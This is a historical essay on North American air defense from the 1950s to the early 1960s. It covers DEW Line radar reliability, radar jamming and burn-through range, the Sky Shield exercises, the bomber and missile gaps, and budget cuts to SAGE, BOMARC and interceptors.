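The FPS-23 was even worse. At times it gave four false alarms a minute, which left the crew 15 seconds to deal with each one. Nearby transmitters could set it off, as could changes in the weather or the power supply. Employees of Federal Electric, the company that ran the stations, lost confidence in the equipment and tended to ignore its bells and lights. This made the 79 percent detection rate less meaningful. If a crew checked only half of the alarms, for example, it would notice about 40 percent of the low-flying aircraft.

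Western Electric reduced the interference by changing the angles of the antennas, and Bell Laboratories designed a display to replace pen recordings that crews could barely read. Neither change solved the main problem. In January 1959, at ADC's request, Federal Electric began keeping people at the FPS-19 screens around the clock, a job the alarms were supposed to make unnecessary.

A later inspection of two eastern sectors, which ADC reported on in July 1962, used ten aircraft as intruders. The crews detected nine, but the tenth, which flew low to test the FPS-23, got through. The FPS-23s failed to register five of the ten crossings, including this one, so the search radars must have caught the other four. Yet performance readings showed the FPS-23s working within acceptable standards, so technicians could not rely on routine checks to find the fault.

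According to Ray, ADC told the Air Force in November 1962 that the FPS-23 had shown "virtually no operational usefulness". The following year, the Air Force closed the 28 stations that transmitted the FPS-23's beams.

### How a bomber hides from radar

A Soviet crew could also have used jamming, which hides an aircraft's faint radar echo behind radio noise on the same frequency. Distance favors the jammer. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the bomber, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. As the bomber comes closer, its echo therefore grows faster than the noise, and at some point the operator can see it. Engineers call this distance the burn-through range. In simplified form, it is:

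R = √(P × G × σ × B / (4π × J × b))

P is the radar's peak power, G is how strongly its antenna concentrates that power, and σ is the bomber's effective reflecting area. J is the jammer's power, B is the width of the frequency band it jams, and b is the width of the band the radar receives.

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command formed in 1957, estimated in 1961 that each Soviet heavy bomber could carry 9,000 watts of jamming power to cover all of the command's radars, according to a NORAD history of the effort against jamming. Those radars used ten main frequency bands, so the average was 900 watts per band. Suppose the radar has a peak power of 2 million watts, an antenna gain of 3,000 and a receiving band 0.2 megahertz wide, and the bomber's reflecting area is 50 square metres.

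If the crew knows the radar's frequency and concentrates the 900 watts on a band 5 megahertz wide, the burn-through range is about 26 km. A jet at 800 km/h covers that distance in two minutes. If the crew has to spread the power across the whole 150-megahertz band that many SAGE search radars used, the range rises to about 141 km, or more than ten minutes of flight. A radar that changes frequency quickly therefore forces the attacker to spread out the noise, and radars in several bands force it to carry more jammers.

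Crews could also drop chaff, thin metal-coated strips that return their own radar echoes. Chaff soon slows down in the air, so a radar that filters out slow-moving echoes can remove much of it.

### The warning of 1955

In the mid-1950s the defenders had a small advantage against jamming. Operators of one common radar could switch among five frequencies, while an enemy crew had to retune its jammer mechanically each time. But a new electronic tube, the carcinotron, could sweep a wide band so fast that it jammed the whole band almost at once. Soviet engineers were beginning to get such tubes, and American analysts thought the radars' advantage would last only two or three years, until 1957 or 1958, about when the first SAGE center was due to open.

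In 1955 Project LAMPLIGHT, a study group from the armed services, warned that the air defense system was vulnerable to the new jammers. It recommended a long-term program to build radars that worked in different frequency bands and could change frequency within them. Engineers had usually designed radars first and added protection against jamming later, and even the sets then entering service had very little protection.

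Exercises with American bombers soon showed that the group was right. In October 1956 and January 1957, SAC crews with new jammers flew through all three of ADC's regions of the country, dropping chaff at random. According to NORAD, they jammed radars completely, and controllers could direct almost no interceptions. SAC had been flying jamming exercises against the defenses since 1950, but its older equipment could not cover most of the radars' frequencies, so commanders had learned little about how the defenses would do against a modern attacker.

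### Seven years of repairs

The Air Force began developing six new radars on different frequencies. A June 1958 plan called for installing such radars at 175 sites in the United States and Canada to replace most of the existing ones. Tests by a Pentagon evaluation group had shown that modified versions of the older radars could also resist jamming, but ADC spent 15 months unsuccessfully asking for money to modify them. In May 1958 General Partridge, NORAD's commander, wrote that further delay "incurs a risk out of proportion" to the cost.

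The Air Force agreed the next month, and new tests that autumn confirmed the modifications worked. Choosing among competing designs took most of 1959, partly because any change to a radar had to be compatible with SAGE. Testers then found faults in the first kits for the main search radar, and the Air Force did not settle on a design until September 1961.

By the end of 1962, seven years after LAMPLIGHT, crews had modified 25 of the 135 height-finding radars in the program and none of the 124 gap-fillers. Of the 56 new search radars still planned after several rounds of cuts, 20 were in place. The defenders had known what to do since 1955, but they could not replace or rebuild hundreds of radars nearly as fast as an attacker could put a new jammer on a bomber.

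Operators also needed practice against jamming, and only SAC had enough aircraft with jammers to provide it. SAC had designed its jammers for use against Soviet radars, so they did not match all of NORAD's frequencies, and SAC was reluctant to reveal what they could do. Joint exercises stopped in February 1958 after a SAC bomber collided with an ADC fighter, and did not resume until October, after the first SAGE center had opened. In March 1959 Partridge warned that the air defense system would be no more than half as effective as it could be in an emergency, given the training that crews were getting.

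### SAGE with and without jamming

The clearest comparison comes from Deep River, a series of tests in 1961 and 1962 that NORAD used to evaluate SAGE together with Missile Master, the Army's control system. SAC flew 12 missions with 30 to 40 aircraft each. NORAD gives these conclusions about SAGE's ability to detect and follow a moderate-sized force at high altitude:

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
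| No jamming | Practically 100 percent effective |
| Moderate jamming with older equipment, plus chaff | Slightly impaired |
| Carcinotron jamming across a wide band | Seriously impaired |
| Either kind of jamming, plus complex maneuvers | Impaired further |

The first result agrees with the nearly perfect interceptions in the 1957 Cape Cod trials, and both sets of tests show that the computers and programs could do their basic job. But by 1962 NORAD believed that the Soviets could jam with one-kilowatt carcinotrons, so a test without jamming was a poor guide to how SAGE would perform in war. The published conclusions give no percentages for the harder conditions, so it is impossible to say how many bombers SAGE would have lost track of. They also cover only high-altitude flights.

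An attacker could also jam the radio instructions to the fighters. ADC had been looking for a remedy since 1948. The digital link was harder to jam than voice radio, but a $23 million program for directional antennas to protect it was canceled. In March 1962 NORAD said that without the antennas it could not guarantee control of its weapons under heavy jamming.

A bomber that jammed radar gave away its direction by transmitting noise, and fighters such as the F-106 carried equipment that let their pilots home in on a jammer. The pilots still had to get close enough to use this equipment, and jammers aimed at the fighters' own radars were also improving.

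### Sky Shield

The largest tests were three exercises called Sky Shield. Planners had scheduled an earlier exercise for September 1959, but NORAD canceled it a few days beforehand and advised the participants to destroy their records. For each Sky Shield, the American and Canadian governments grounded nearly all civilian aircraft so that the bombers could jam without endangering airliners. The main published account of the results is *This Is Only a Test*, a 2002 Smithsonian magazine article by the researcher Roger Mola.

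The first exercise, on 10 September 1960, lasted six hours. SAC provided an "enemy" force of 310 bombers, some attacking high and others low. About 360 interceptors took off 1,129 times, and their pilots tried to engage bombers on 730 of those flights. Missile crews simulated another 402 engagements, 350 with the Army's Nikes and 52 with BOMARCs.

Sky Shield II, on 14 October 1961, lasted 12 hours and involved about 50 percent more sorties than the first Sky Shield. B-47s came in low and dropped chaff, while B-52s flew at 35,000 to 42,000 feet and eight British Vulcan bombers flew at up to 56,000 feet. An American fighter found the first Vulcan near Labrador and claimed the first "kill" of the day, but the other seven crossed eastern Canada and landed in Newfoundland without meeting a fighter. One B-52 disappeared over the Atlantic with its crew of eight.

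The third exercise, on 2 September 1962, also tested how quickly controllers could clear the sky of civilian traffic in a nuclear attack. The Air Force sent up 319 small jets to stand in for airliners, and controllers had all of them on the ground within 72 minutes.

NORAD gave the Joint Chiefs a detailed secret report on the exercises, and most of the results remained classified until 1997. According to Smithsonian magazine, nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection. Of the flights that radar detected, 40 percent escaped tracking by changing their altitude or the size or shape of their formation. SAGE tracked less than a third of the distance aircraft flew within radar coverage. Chaff disrupted it so badly that crews had to go back to tracking by hand, and they could not locate some bombers until long after the bombers could have released their weapons.

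### Where the one-quarter figure comes from

Histories of Sky Shield often say that the defenders would have stopped about a quarter of the bombers. The 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, an Air National Guard page, says that the defenders defeated about 25 percent of the attackers and credits the figure to "later disclosures." The likely source is Mola's article, but Mola gave a quarter as the upper limit, writing that "no more than one-fourth" would have been intercepted.

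The article gives no count of bombers or interceptions to support the fraction, and does not say whether it covers one exercise or all three. The other results make it plausible for low-flying bombers. If half escaped detection and 40 percent of the rest escaped tracking, the defenders could track only 30 percent. They would have had to intercept five out of six of those to stop a quarter of the force. High-flying bombers were easier to detect, so a figure for the whole force might have been higher.

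General Laurence Kuter, who had replaced Partridge at NORAD, refused to give a score. He said the bombers had presented themselves as targets so that crews could practice, and that safety rules had distorted many of the results. The exercises also left out nuclear explosions and other battle damage.

Some of these conditions helped the defenders. They knew the date weeks ahead, and with civilian aircraft on the ground they had far fewer tracks to identify. The exercises counted anything under 5,000 feet as "low altitude", but NORAD admitted that a real attacker would fly lower, where its radars were weakest. The bombers benefited from safety rules that limited what fighter pilots could do, and from their numbers, since the 310 bombers outnumbered the 200 or so that NORAD thought the Soviets could send on two-way missions. It is therefore hard to say whether a real attack would have gone better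 or worse for the defenders than the exercises did.

SAC's response to the exercises is evidence that the defenses were dangerous to some bombers. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, argues that the exercises exposed weaknesses in SAC's tactics, which still relied on high-altitude formations. SAC switched to single bombers flying low and strengthened its aircraft to do so. It would have had less reason to change if high-flying formations had been getting through easily. But Soviet commanders could have made the same change, and North American radars missed low-flying bombers most often.

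### The charge that SAGE could not have worked

Some of the people who built SAGE later called it useless for war, including Les Earnest, the Lincoln engineer who had worked on weapons control. The tests support much of this criticism. SAGE did well against bombers that flew high and did not jam, but an attacker had strong reasons to fly low, use jammers and drop chaff.

The criticism's force depends partly on what jamming equipment Soviet bombers carried. NORAD's figure of 9,000 watts per bomber was an estimate, and earlier American estimates of the Soviet bomber force had been much too high. Older jammers impaired SAGE only slightly in Deep River. If Soviet crews had relied on such equipment in the late 1950s, SAGE could have directed many interceptions at high altitude.

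The direction centers were another weakness. The usual figure for the strength of their buildings is 5 pounds per square inch of blast pressure above normal. A one-megaton bomb exploding in the air produces that pressure about 7 km away. Even a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, would produce it at nearly 2 km, because the distance grows with the cube root of the bomb's power. Smithsonian magazine's description of the buildings as able to survive anything but a direct nuclear hit is therefore almost certainly wrong.

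Some centers were on SAC bases, so a bomb meant for the bombers could also have destroyed the computer directing the defense. The radars and telephone lines outside had even less protection. The Air Force later planned underground centers but canceled them.

In an attack by bombers alone, a center could have directed some interceptions before the first bombs fell. In Sky Shield II, fighters intercepted bombers as far as 350 miles out over the Atlantic. But most engagements took place over or near major cities, where a real bomber might already have been close enough to attack.

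### What a partial defense was worth

If the Soviets had sent 200 bombers with one bomb each and the defenders had stopped a quarter of them, up to 50 fewer bombs would have exploded, which could have saved millions of lives. The other 150 could still have destroyed most large North American cities. SAGE may have met the standard of General Vandenberg, who in 1953 had called a 25 percent defense highly efficient, but it fell far short of the 60 or 70 percent that the Summer Study had hoped to stop.

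Warning of an attack was easier than intercepting the bombers. A defense had to find and stop each bomber, but SAC only needed to know that an attack was coming. If each of ten low-flying bombers had a 50 percent chance of escaping detection, the chance that all ten would escape would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Heavy jamming along the DEW Line would also have warned SAC, even if nobody could count the aircraft behind it.

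This calculation assumes that each bomber's chance of being detected is independent of the others'. Crews who knew about a gap in the radar coverage could all have flown through it, and operators who no longer trusted their alarms might have ignored the whole group. The FPS-23 had both problems, so the DEW Line gave much more reliable warning of a high-altitude raid than of a small, well-planned attack at low level.

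## The arrival of the intercontinental missile, 1953 to 1962

In 1957 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. It had perhaps 100 to 135 by then. It also had four launchers for intercontinental missiles, which SAGE and its interceptors could not stop. The agencies went on to overestimate the Soviet missile force as well.

### The bomber gap

In the 1954 May Day parade, a single Bison jet bomber flew over Moscow. A year later, American observers at the parade rehearsals saw as many as ten in formation. This badly upset the forecasts. Analysts had expected mass production to start in the third quarter of 1955 and to put 50 Bisons in service by mid-1957, according to a briefing for the National Security Council (*May Day*, 1955).

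Soviet pilots made the force look larger still at an air show that summer. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history that reprints the original estimates, the same ten Bisons apparently circled past the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought there were at least 20. Analysts assumed a total of up to 40, because some aircraft are always under repair. The Soviets had probably built only those ten. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives a slightly different account, in which ten Bears and Bisons flew past six times.

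Forecasts of the Soviet bomber force grew quickly. In 1954 the intelligence agencies expected about 100 jet heavy bombers by the middle of 1959. In March 1956 they expected 400 Bisons and 300 turboprop Bears by that date, although they thought only about 75 heavy bombers were already in service. They admitted that their evidence was incomplete and that they had relied partly on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think necessary. They judged, for example, that Soviet leaders would put a large effort into building bombers because the bombers would have to get through "an ever-improving defense", so the American defense program had become a reason to forecast a larger threat.

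That spring General Curtis LeMay, the commander of SAC, told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviet Union would have more long-range bombers than the United States by the end of the decade. He wanted more B-52s, and Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force budget.

Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, American U-2 spy planes made eight flights over communist countries, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the photographs disproved this and settled the controversy.

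The forecasts nevertheless rose again. In January 1957 the agencies approved *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960*, which predicted 500 Bisons and 300 Bears, although it put the number of Bisons then in service at only 40. Photographs of airfields could correct the current count, but they could not show how many bombers Soviet factories would build over the next three and a half years.

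The head of Army intelligence disagreed with the forecast. He pointed out that the Soviets were building two or three Bisons a month and would need more than ten a month to reach 500. At the existing rate they would have about 180. Even that figure was too high, because by April 1958 they had built about 85 and had almost stopped production. The agencies now expected a total of 100 to 200 heavy bombers and tankers in mid-1960, at most a quarter of what they had predicted a year and a half earlier.

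The error concerned heavy bombers that could reach the United States and return. The Soviets also had about 900 Badgers, twin-engine jet bombers that could reach much of the country on one-way flights. In 1956, analysts estimated that the Soviets could send 600 bombers against the United States, most of them medium bombers whose crews would not come back. The defenses therefore faced a real threat, but it depended on Soviet commanders being willing to sacrifice those crews.

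### Missile warnings before 1957

The Army Air Forces had begun thinking about missile defense in January 1946. Planners imagined missiles flying at up to 5,000 miles per hour (8,000 km/h) and as high as 100 miles (160 km). By December, the service's guided missiles division had concluded that no existing equipment could detect, identify, intercept and destroy such a weapon. According to Schaffel, missile defense made little progress over the next few years because defense against bombers seemed more urgent.

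In July 1953, the same month the Bull committee recommended a large bomber defense, intelligence reports indicated that Soviet missile work was moving faster than expected. The Air Force asked Lincoln Laboratory to study the problem and then gave three study contracts to industry. The studies, known as WIZARD 3, confirmed that existing technology could not intercept an ICBM. But they made warning of an attack more practical by leading to a radar with a range of 3,000 miles (4,800 km), which worked with computers to calculate a missile's path. From a hill near Cambridge, Massachusetts, it could detect missiles launched from Florida.

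In an October 1954 estimate, the intelligence agencies thought a Soviet ICBM might be ready by 1960 but probably not before 1963. RAND had also guessed 1960. In 1956, the continental air defense command warned the Joint Chiefs about missiles and said it needed a vast improvement "in an extremely short time".

As late as March 1957, the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were developing an ICBM, though they believed the missile was a high priority and expected it to be ready in 1960 or 1961. In the same estimate, they judged that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit in 1957 and would probably try hard to be first.

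### August to October 1957

On 21 August 1957, a Soviet R-7 missile flew about 6,500 km from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka Peninsula. It was the first full-range flight of an ICBM, although the dummy warhead broke up on re-entry. Western Electric had turned over the DEW Line three weeks earlier, and the Air Force had formally taken possession eight days before the flight. The Soviet news agency TASS announced the test on 26 August, and on 4 October another R-7 put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. The first SAGE center did not open until June 1958.

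Despite the successful test, the Soviets had no operational ICBM launchers until mid-1960, so RAND's guess about the date was a good one. The delay gave SAGE about two years in which only bombers could reach most American cities from Soviet territory, but SAGE was only partly built during that time.

President Eisenhower knew from U-2 flights and radar tracking of missile tests that the Soviets were not ready to attack with ICBMs. He said publicly that they had only "put one small ball in the air" and that it did not worry him "one iota". According to Arms Control Wonk, his popularity fell sharply. Many officials, scientists and journalists thought he was too calm. They correctly saw that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead, but the Soviets still had to build launch sites, produce missiles and train crews, as Eisenhower recognized.

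### Why the defenses could not be adapted

An ICBM's engines burn for only a few minutes. The warhead then coasts through space and falls toward its target. Its speed and height depend mainly on how far it has to go.

Take a flight of 10,000 km, a quarter of the way around the Earth. Let α be half the angle between the launch site and the target, measured at the Earth's center, so α is 45 degrees. If we ignore the air, the Earth's rotation and the distance covered while the engines burn, the path that needs the least speed has these values:

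starting speed = √(2gR × sin α / (1 + sin α))

peak height = (R / 2) × (sin α + cos α − 1)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s², and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The starting speed is about 7.2 km/s, or 26,000 km/h, and the peak height is about 1,320 km. The flight takes about 32 minutes. Schaffel gives 33 to 46 minutes for a Soviet ICBM aimed at the United States. A bomber flying at 800 km/h would need 12.5 hours to cover the same distance.

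The planners of 1946 had therefore underestimated the speed by a factor of three and the height by a factor of eight. The equipment of the 1950s fell short at every stage of an interception:

| Task | Against a bomber at 800 km/h | Against a warhead on the 10,000 km path |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by the DEW Line | Flies at 10 to 15 km, within the search radar's 300 km range | Passes about 1,100 km above the line if the target is 3,200 km farther south |
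| Tracking by SAGE | Moves 3.3 km in a 15-second computer cycle | Moves more than 100 km in a cycle |
| Interception | Stays within reach of fighters and missiles for hours | Falls the last 30 km in about 11 seconds |

The last figure ignores air resistance, which would slow the warhead somewhat. The later version of BOMARC could fly no higher than about thirty kilometres, and fighters could not climb nearly that high. BOMARC would have taken minutes to reach that height, and its crew would then have had less than one SAGE cycle to hit the warhead. A longer-range radar would have solved the detection problem, and a faster computer might have solved the tracking problem, but the Air Force would still have needed a new weapon.

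The Army said it was building a missile defense. Lieutenant General Mickelsen, who commanded its antiaircraft missiles, claimed in mid-1956 that Nike could already destroy any known guided missile and would be effective against ICBMs when they appeared. That November the Army began developing Nike Zeus, a new missile for use against warheads at high altitude. The Air Force disagreed. Its assistant secretary for research told a House committee in 1959 that no active missile defense, including Nike, was likely to work and that the money would be better spent on American ICBMs.

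Each service was defending its own budget. The Army had the stronger long-term case, because in 1962 test versions of Nike Zeus came close enough to real missile warheads over the Pacific to have destroyed them with a nuclear explosion. But the Army never deployed Nike Zeus, and no North American weapon in service between 1957 and 1962 could stop an ICBM.

### Fifteen minutes of warning

The Air Force asked in June 1955 for three northern radar stations to detect missiles, but the Defense Department showed little interest. The Air Force submitted a similar plan in the weeks after Sputnik, and the department and Congress quickly agreed. Construction of the resulting Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) began in the summer of 1958. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, started operating on 31 December 1960, followed by Clear in Alaska in June 1961 and Fylingdales in England in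 September 1963.

BMEWS used very large radars to watch the space above the Arctic. They sent out fan-shaped beams at two low angles, one above the other, and a rising missile passed through both. The radar measured the missile's position in each beam, and a computer calculated its path from the two positions and the time between them. The computer could also estimate roughly where the warhead would land, because a coasting warhead follows a predictable curve, while an aircraft can turn. The stations sent their results to NORAD, which passed them to SAC and the Pentagon at the same time.

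The radar horizon still limited how early a station could detect a missile. A station under the 10,000 km path, 6,000 km from the launch site, would be 4,000 km from the target, about the distance from Thule to New York. The missile would rise above the station's horizon about eight minutes after launch, when it was nearly 1,000 km high, leaving about 24 minutes before it landed.

The actual warning could be shorter. The beams pointed a few degrees above the horizon, so the missile reached them a minute or two later, and the computer and the people at NORAD also needed time. Missiles could also take shorter or lower paths, or pass well to one side of a station. The Air Force therefore asked for a minimum of 15 minutes, a figure it chose because SAC's bombers and the fighters needed at least that long to get into the air.

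Fifteen minutes of warning was enough for crews on alert beside loaded bombers to take off, but far too short for the dispersal and evacuation that the DEW Line's hours of warning were supposed to allow. The fighters would take off to survive the missiles and then meet the Soviet bombers that American planners expected to follow. But the Air Force feared that missiles could destroy all or part of SAGE before the first bombers reached the DEW Line, which might have left the fighters with nobody to direct them.

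### The missile gap

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged Americans to believe that he had many ICBMs. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ballistic missiles, and in November he said that one factory had produced 250 in a year. American ICBMs were only starting to enter service. Critics of the Eisenhower administration warned of a "missile gap" that would let the Soviets destroy SAC's bombers on the ground.

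In December 1957 the intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs two or three years after getting their first ten. In a similar estimate the next year, analysts explained that they had chosen such numbers arbitrarily to measure what Soviet industry could do, and did not mean them as a forecast of what it would do. By early 1960 they were making actual forecasts. Their estimates of how many missiles the Soviets would have on launchers in mid-1961 fell as that date approached and passed:

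| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force view |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 |

The main estimate in the last row is for September rather than mid-1961. According to the CIA history, only four launchers for the R-7, which American analysts called the SS-6, ever became operational.

Army and Navy intelligence officers came closest to the true number, estimating in June 1961 that the Soviets had no more than a few ICBM launchers. A year earlier, the Army's intelligence chief had criticized analysts for dismissing the lack of evidence for launch sites, which he considered a reason to lower the estimate. The Air Force gave more weight to Soviet ambitions and to the large areas that the United States had not photographed. Its view had some basis. When Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary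 Powers's U-2 on 1 May 1960, he was on his way to photograph a suspected ICBM base at Plesetsk, which was in fact the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union at the time.

Photographs from the first spy satellites soon made up for the loss of the U-2 flights. By September 1961, analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to base ICBMs. That spring, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel passing secrets to the West, had told them that Khrushchev's claims were a bluff, but warned that the situation would be different in two or three years.

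The R-7 was a reliable rocket but a poor weapon. It was twice the size of the first American ICBMs, and its supercooled fuel could not be stored on board, so crews had to load it before launch. Soviet leaders decided to build very few and wait for a smaller missile, the SS-7. American analysts had correctly judged that the Soviets wanted a large missile force, but wrongly assumed they would build it with the first missile that worked.

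### When missiles became the larger threat

*US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, a Natural Resources Defense Council working paper by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, gives the most convenient yearly figures. The table compares them with those in the CIA history and in the estimates that history reprints.

| Year | Heavy bombers, Norris and colleagues | Heavy bombers, CIA | ICBM launchers, Norris and colleagues | ICBM launchers, CIA |
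|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 22 | 75 | 0 | – |
| 1957 | 28 | – | 0 | – |
| 1958 | 50 | 100–125 | 0 | – |
| 1959 | 75 | 100–150 (forecast) | 0 | – |
| 1960 | 104 | 135 | 4 | 4 |
| 1961 | 120 | 150 | 10 | 10–25 |
| 1962 | 133 | 140 (forecast) | 30 | 36 |
| 1963 | 150 | 130 (forecast) | 80 | 75–125 (forecast) |
| 1964 | 173 | 120 (forecast) | 180 | 200–400 (forecast) |
| 1965 | 163 | 100 (forecast) | 225 | – |

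Norris and colleagues give totals for the end of each year, while most of the CIA figures are for earlier in the year and some of them include tankers. These differences do not explain why the CIA figure for 1956 is more than three times theirs. A later edition, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), attributes disagreements among American agencies to secrecy, different counting rules and bureaucratic politics. The two sets of figures are much closer from 1960 on, and neither set comes close to the 800 heavy bombers that analysts had predicted.

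Norris and colleagues estimate that ICBM launchers first outnumbered heavy bombers at the end of 1964, by 180 to 173. If submarine-launched missiles are included, missiles overtook bombers a year earlier, by 152 to 150. But a bomber could carry several weapons. Norris and colleagues credit the 173 bombers of 1964 with 722 weapons, four times as many as the ICBMs carried. ICBMs did not carry more weapons than bombers until 1968.

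For air defense planners, the change came sooner. Even a few dozen missiles could destroy SAC bases, SAGE centers and cities before any bomber arrived, and nobody could shoot them down. In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies thought the Soviet ICBM force was already a grave threat to some American cities but only a limited threat to the nuclear forces based in the United States. The two or three years Penkovskiy had spoken of ended in 1963 or 1964, when the number of Soviet launchers was more than doubling each year. Missiles therefore became the more dangerous threat in the early 1960s, while bombers still carried most of the Soviet weapons that could reach North America.

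### Did the defenses push the Soviets toward missiles?

If Soviet leaders stopped building heavy bombers because of North American defenses, then the defenses succeeded in a way that no interception test could measure. They would also have encouraged the Soviets to build intercontinental missiles, which made the defenses obsolete.

American analysts saw some evidence for this in 1958. They suggested that the Soviets had cut bomber production because their leaders were dissatisfied with both the Bison, which lacked range, and the Bear, which was slow. They also suggested that improved American defenses had made both bombers less effective, and that progress with missiles had given the Soviets an alternative. But these were guesses, and two years earlier analysts had used the same improving defenses to explain why the Soviets would build more bombers.

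The Soviet missile program began before the North American defenses were built, so the defenses did not start it. Soviet engineers had been working on long-range missiles since the late 1940s, with help from about 400 captured German specialists. The Soviet government ordered development of the R-7 in May 1954, seven months before Western Electric received the contract for the full DEW Line and four years before the first SAGE center opened. Soviet leaders may already have expected stronger American defenses, but those defenses were not yet in place.

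Khrushchev's memoirs offer some support for a smaller effect. He recalled that the Bison could reach the United States but could not get home. When its designer suggested landing in Mexico, Khrushchev mocked the idea. He also recalled doubting that the aircraft could get through heavy antiaircraft fire, and complained about its cost and poor flight-test record. Air defense was one of his objections, but the range problem would have existed even without North American defenses.

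Missiles also suited Khrushchev politically because they let him threaten the United States cheaply. Penkovskiy said that Khrushchev exaggerated their number to make Western leaders plan as if the Soviet Union were already much stronger. Khrushchev called bombers obsolete in 1957, but he later softened this view, and the Soviet air force kept its bombers.

The defenses probably gave Soviet leaders another reason to limit their heavy bomber force once missiles looked promising. The evidence that the defenses had a larger effect is weak. Khrushchev dictated his memoirs more than a decade after the decisions, when he had good reason to present the choice of missiles as farsighted.

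## Cuts to the bomber defenses, 1957 to 1965

The United States began cutting its bomber defenses before the Soviet Union had flown an intercontinental missile. In 1956 the Air Force had to turn the approvals of 1953 and 1954 into firm contracts, and found it could not pay for everything. For the next five years it kept opening new radars, computer centers and missile sites while cutting the plans they belonged to.

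BOMARC, the long-range antiaircraft missile, ran into trouble first. In September 1955 the Air Force expected 40 squadrons of 120 missiles each to cost $2 billion, not counting the missile shelters. A year later the estimate was $3.5 billion, which raised the cost per missile from about $420,000 to about $730,000. According to McMullen, Air Force headquarters told ADC that it could not fund the program and proposed 22 squadrons. ADC replied that even 40 would give only minimum coverage of vital targets.

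### The delays of 1957

By the spring of 1957 the Defense Department wanted to "stretch out" the program, postponing completion dates to reduce each year's cost. Some congressmen took this to mean that the Soviet threat had shrunk. Major General Frank Bogart, the Air Force budget director, told them in April that the threat was much greater than four or five years earlier. He admitted that the Air Force had lowered its estimate of how fast the Soviets were building heavy bombers, but said it still expected them to end up with as many as it had previously forecast. The intelligence agencies had used similar reasoning that January to predict 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

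Running costs were also rising. ADC's budget for operations and maintenance grew from $150 million in fiscal year 1955 to $252 million in fiscal year 1957. For fiscal year 1958, which began in July 1957, ADC asked for $420 million, but the Defense Department cut the request to $305 million. Each radar or fighter squadron that entered service needed crews, fuel and spare parts, which made the rest of the system harder to afford.

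Congress agreed to buy enough new F-106 interceptors for 26 squadrons, not the 40 the Air Force wanted, so the force would have to shrink as older aircraft retired. The interceptor force peaked at 69 squadrons in mid-1957 and was down to 63 by the end of the year.

Some of the savings widened gaps that the program was supposed to close. ADC planned 235 gap-filler radars to detect low-flying bombers and replace the volunteers of the Ground Observer Corps, but it had money for only 163 and had 47 working at the end of 1957. It nevertheless proposed in August of that year to take the volunteers off daily duty. The Air Force announced the change in November without revealing that it meant to disband the corps in 1959.

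### BOMARC against Nike

Representative George Mahon of Texas, who led the House hearings on the defense budget, had supported better air defense early on, but by March 1958 he had doubts. He reasoned that the previous year's cuts had done no irreparable harm, so Congress could make more. A colleague, Errett Scrivner of Kansas, had come back from air defense headquarters believing that the Air Force would soon ask for $15 billion to $18 billion a year. Lieutenant General John Gerhart would not confirm this. He said he knew of people who thought $17 billion a year would buy a totally effective defense, but that they did not control Air Force policy.

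The Air Force concluded that Congress would never pay for 40 BOMARC squadrons and reduced the plan to 31 bases that spring. Congress was also paying for the Army's Nike missiles, which defended a single city or base at short range. BOMARC could fly 200 to 400 miles (320 to 640 km) to meet bombers before they got near their targets, but many members thought the two services were building weapons for the same job. A country could sensibly buy both, but it still had to decide how to divide a limited budget between them.

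Neil McElroy, who had replaced Charles Wilson as Secretary of Defense, could not settle it either. In the spring of 1959 he told a Senate committee that he had not decided how to divide the money and suggested that Congress "hold our feet to the fire". After hearing the same evidence, a Senate committee then recommended spending nothing more on Nike, while a House committee recommended spending nothing more on BOMARC.

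### The Master Air Defense Plan and the F-108

The Senate committee told the Defense Department to write a plan that would give Congress some basis for a decision. The Joint Chiefs were deadlocked, so civilians in McElroy's office wrote the Master Air Defense Plan and issued it on 19 June 1959. It kept both missiles but reduced BOMARC to 18 squadrons, two of them in Canada. It also proposed saving $1.3 billion on SAGE by building a simpler version in the central and south-central states, and it removed money for more gap-fillers and for the new radars that were supposed to resist jamming. Congress broadly accepted the plan.

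In September the Air Force canceled the F-108, an interceptor that would have flown at three times the speed of sound and replaced the fighters then entering service. General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, had realized that the government would pay for only one aircraft that fast, and he chose to keep the B-70, a bomber for SAC. He later said that he had lost more sleep over this choice than over any other. The Air Force had been putting its striking force ahead of its defenses since 1946.

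The same cuts ended planned improvements to the DEW Line. ADC had wanted newer search and height-finding radars for the line by 1962 or 1963. According to the ADC Historical Division, the command learned in January 1960 that the Air Force had canceled them and that the line would have to keep using its existing equipment.

### The reappraisal of March 1960

On January 14, 1960, Thomas Gates, who had been Secretary of Defense for six weeks, testified before Mahon's committee. Mahon read out the committee's finding that the country had spent $30 billion on air defense in ten years, and added that existing plans would bring the total to $50 billion. Gates replied that the program was in good shape but needed continuous review. According to *Peak Deployment*, a history of the period, Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet in Moscow the same day that a future war would begin with missile attacks deep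 inside a country.

Defense officials also told the committee that tests of the longer-range BOMARC B were encouraging, when in fact all five launches up to then had failed.

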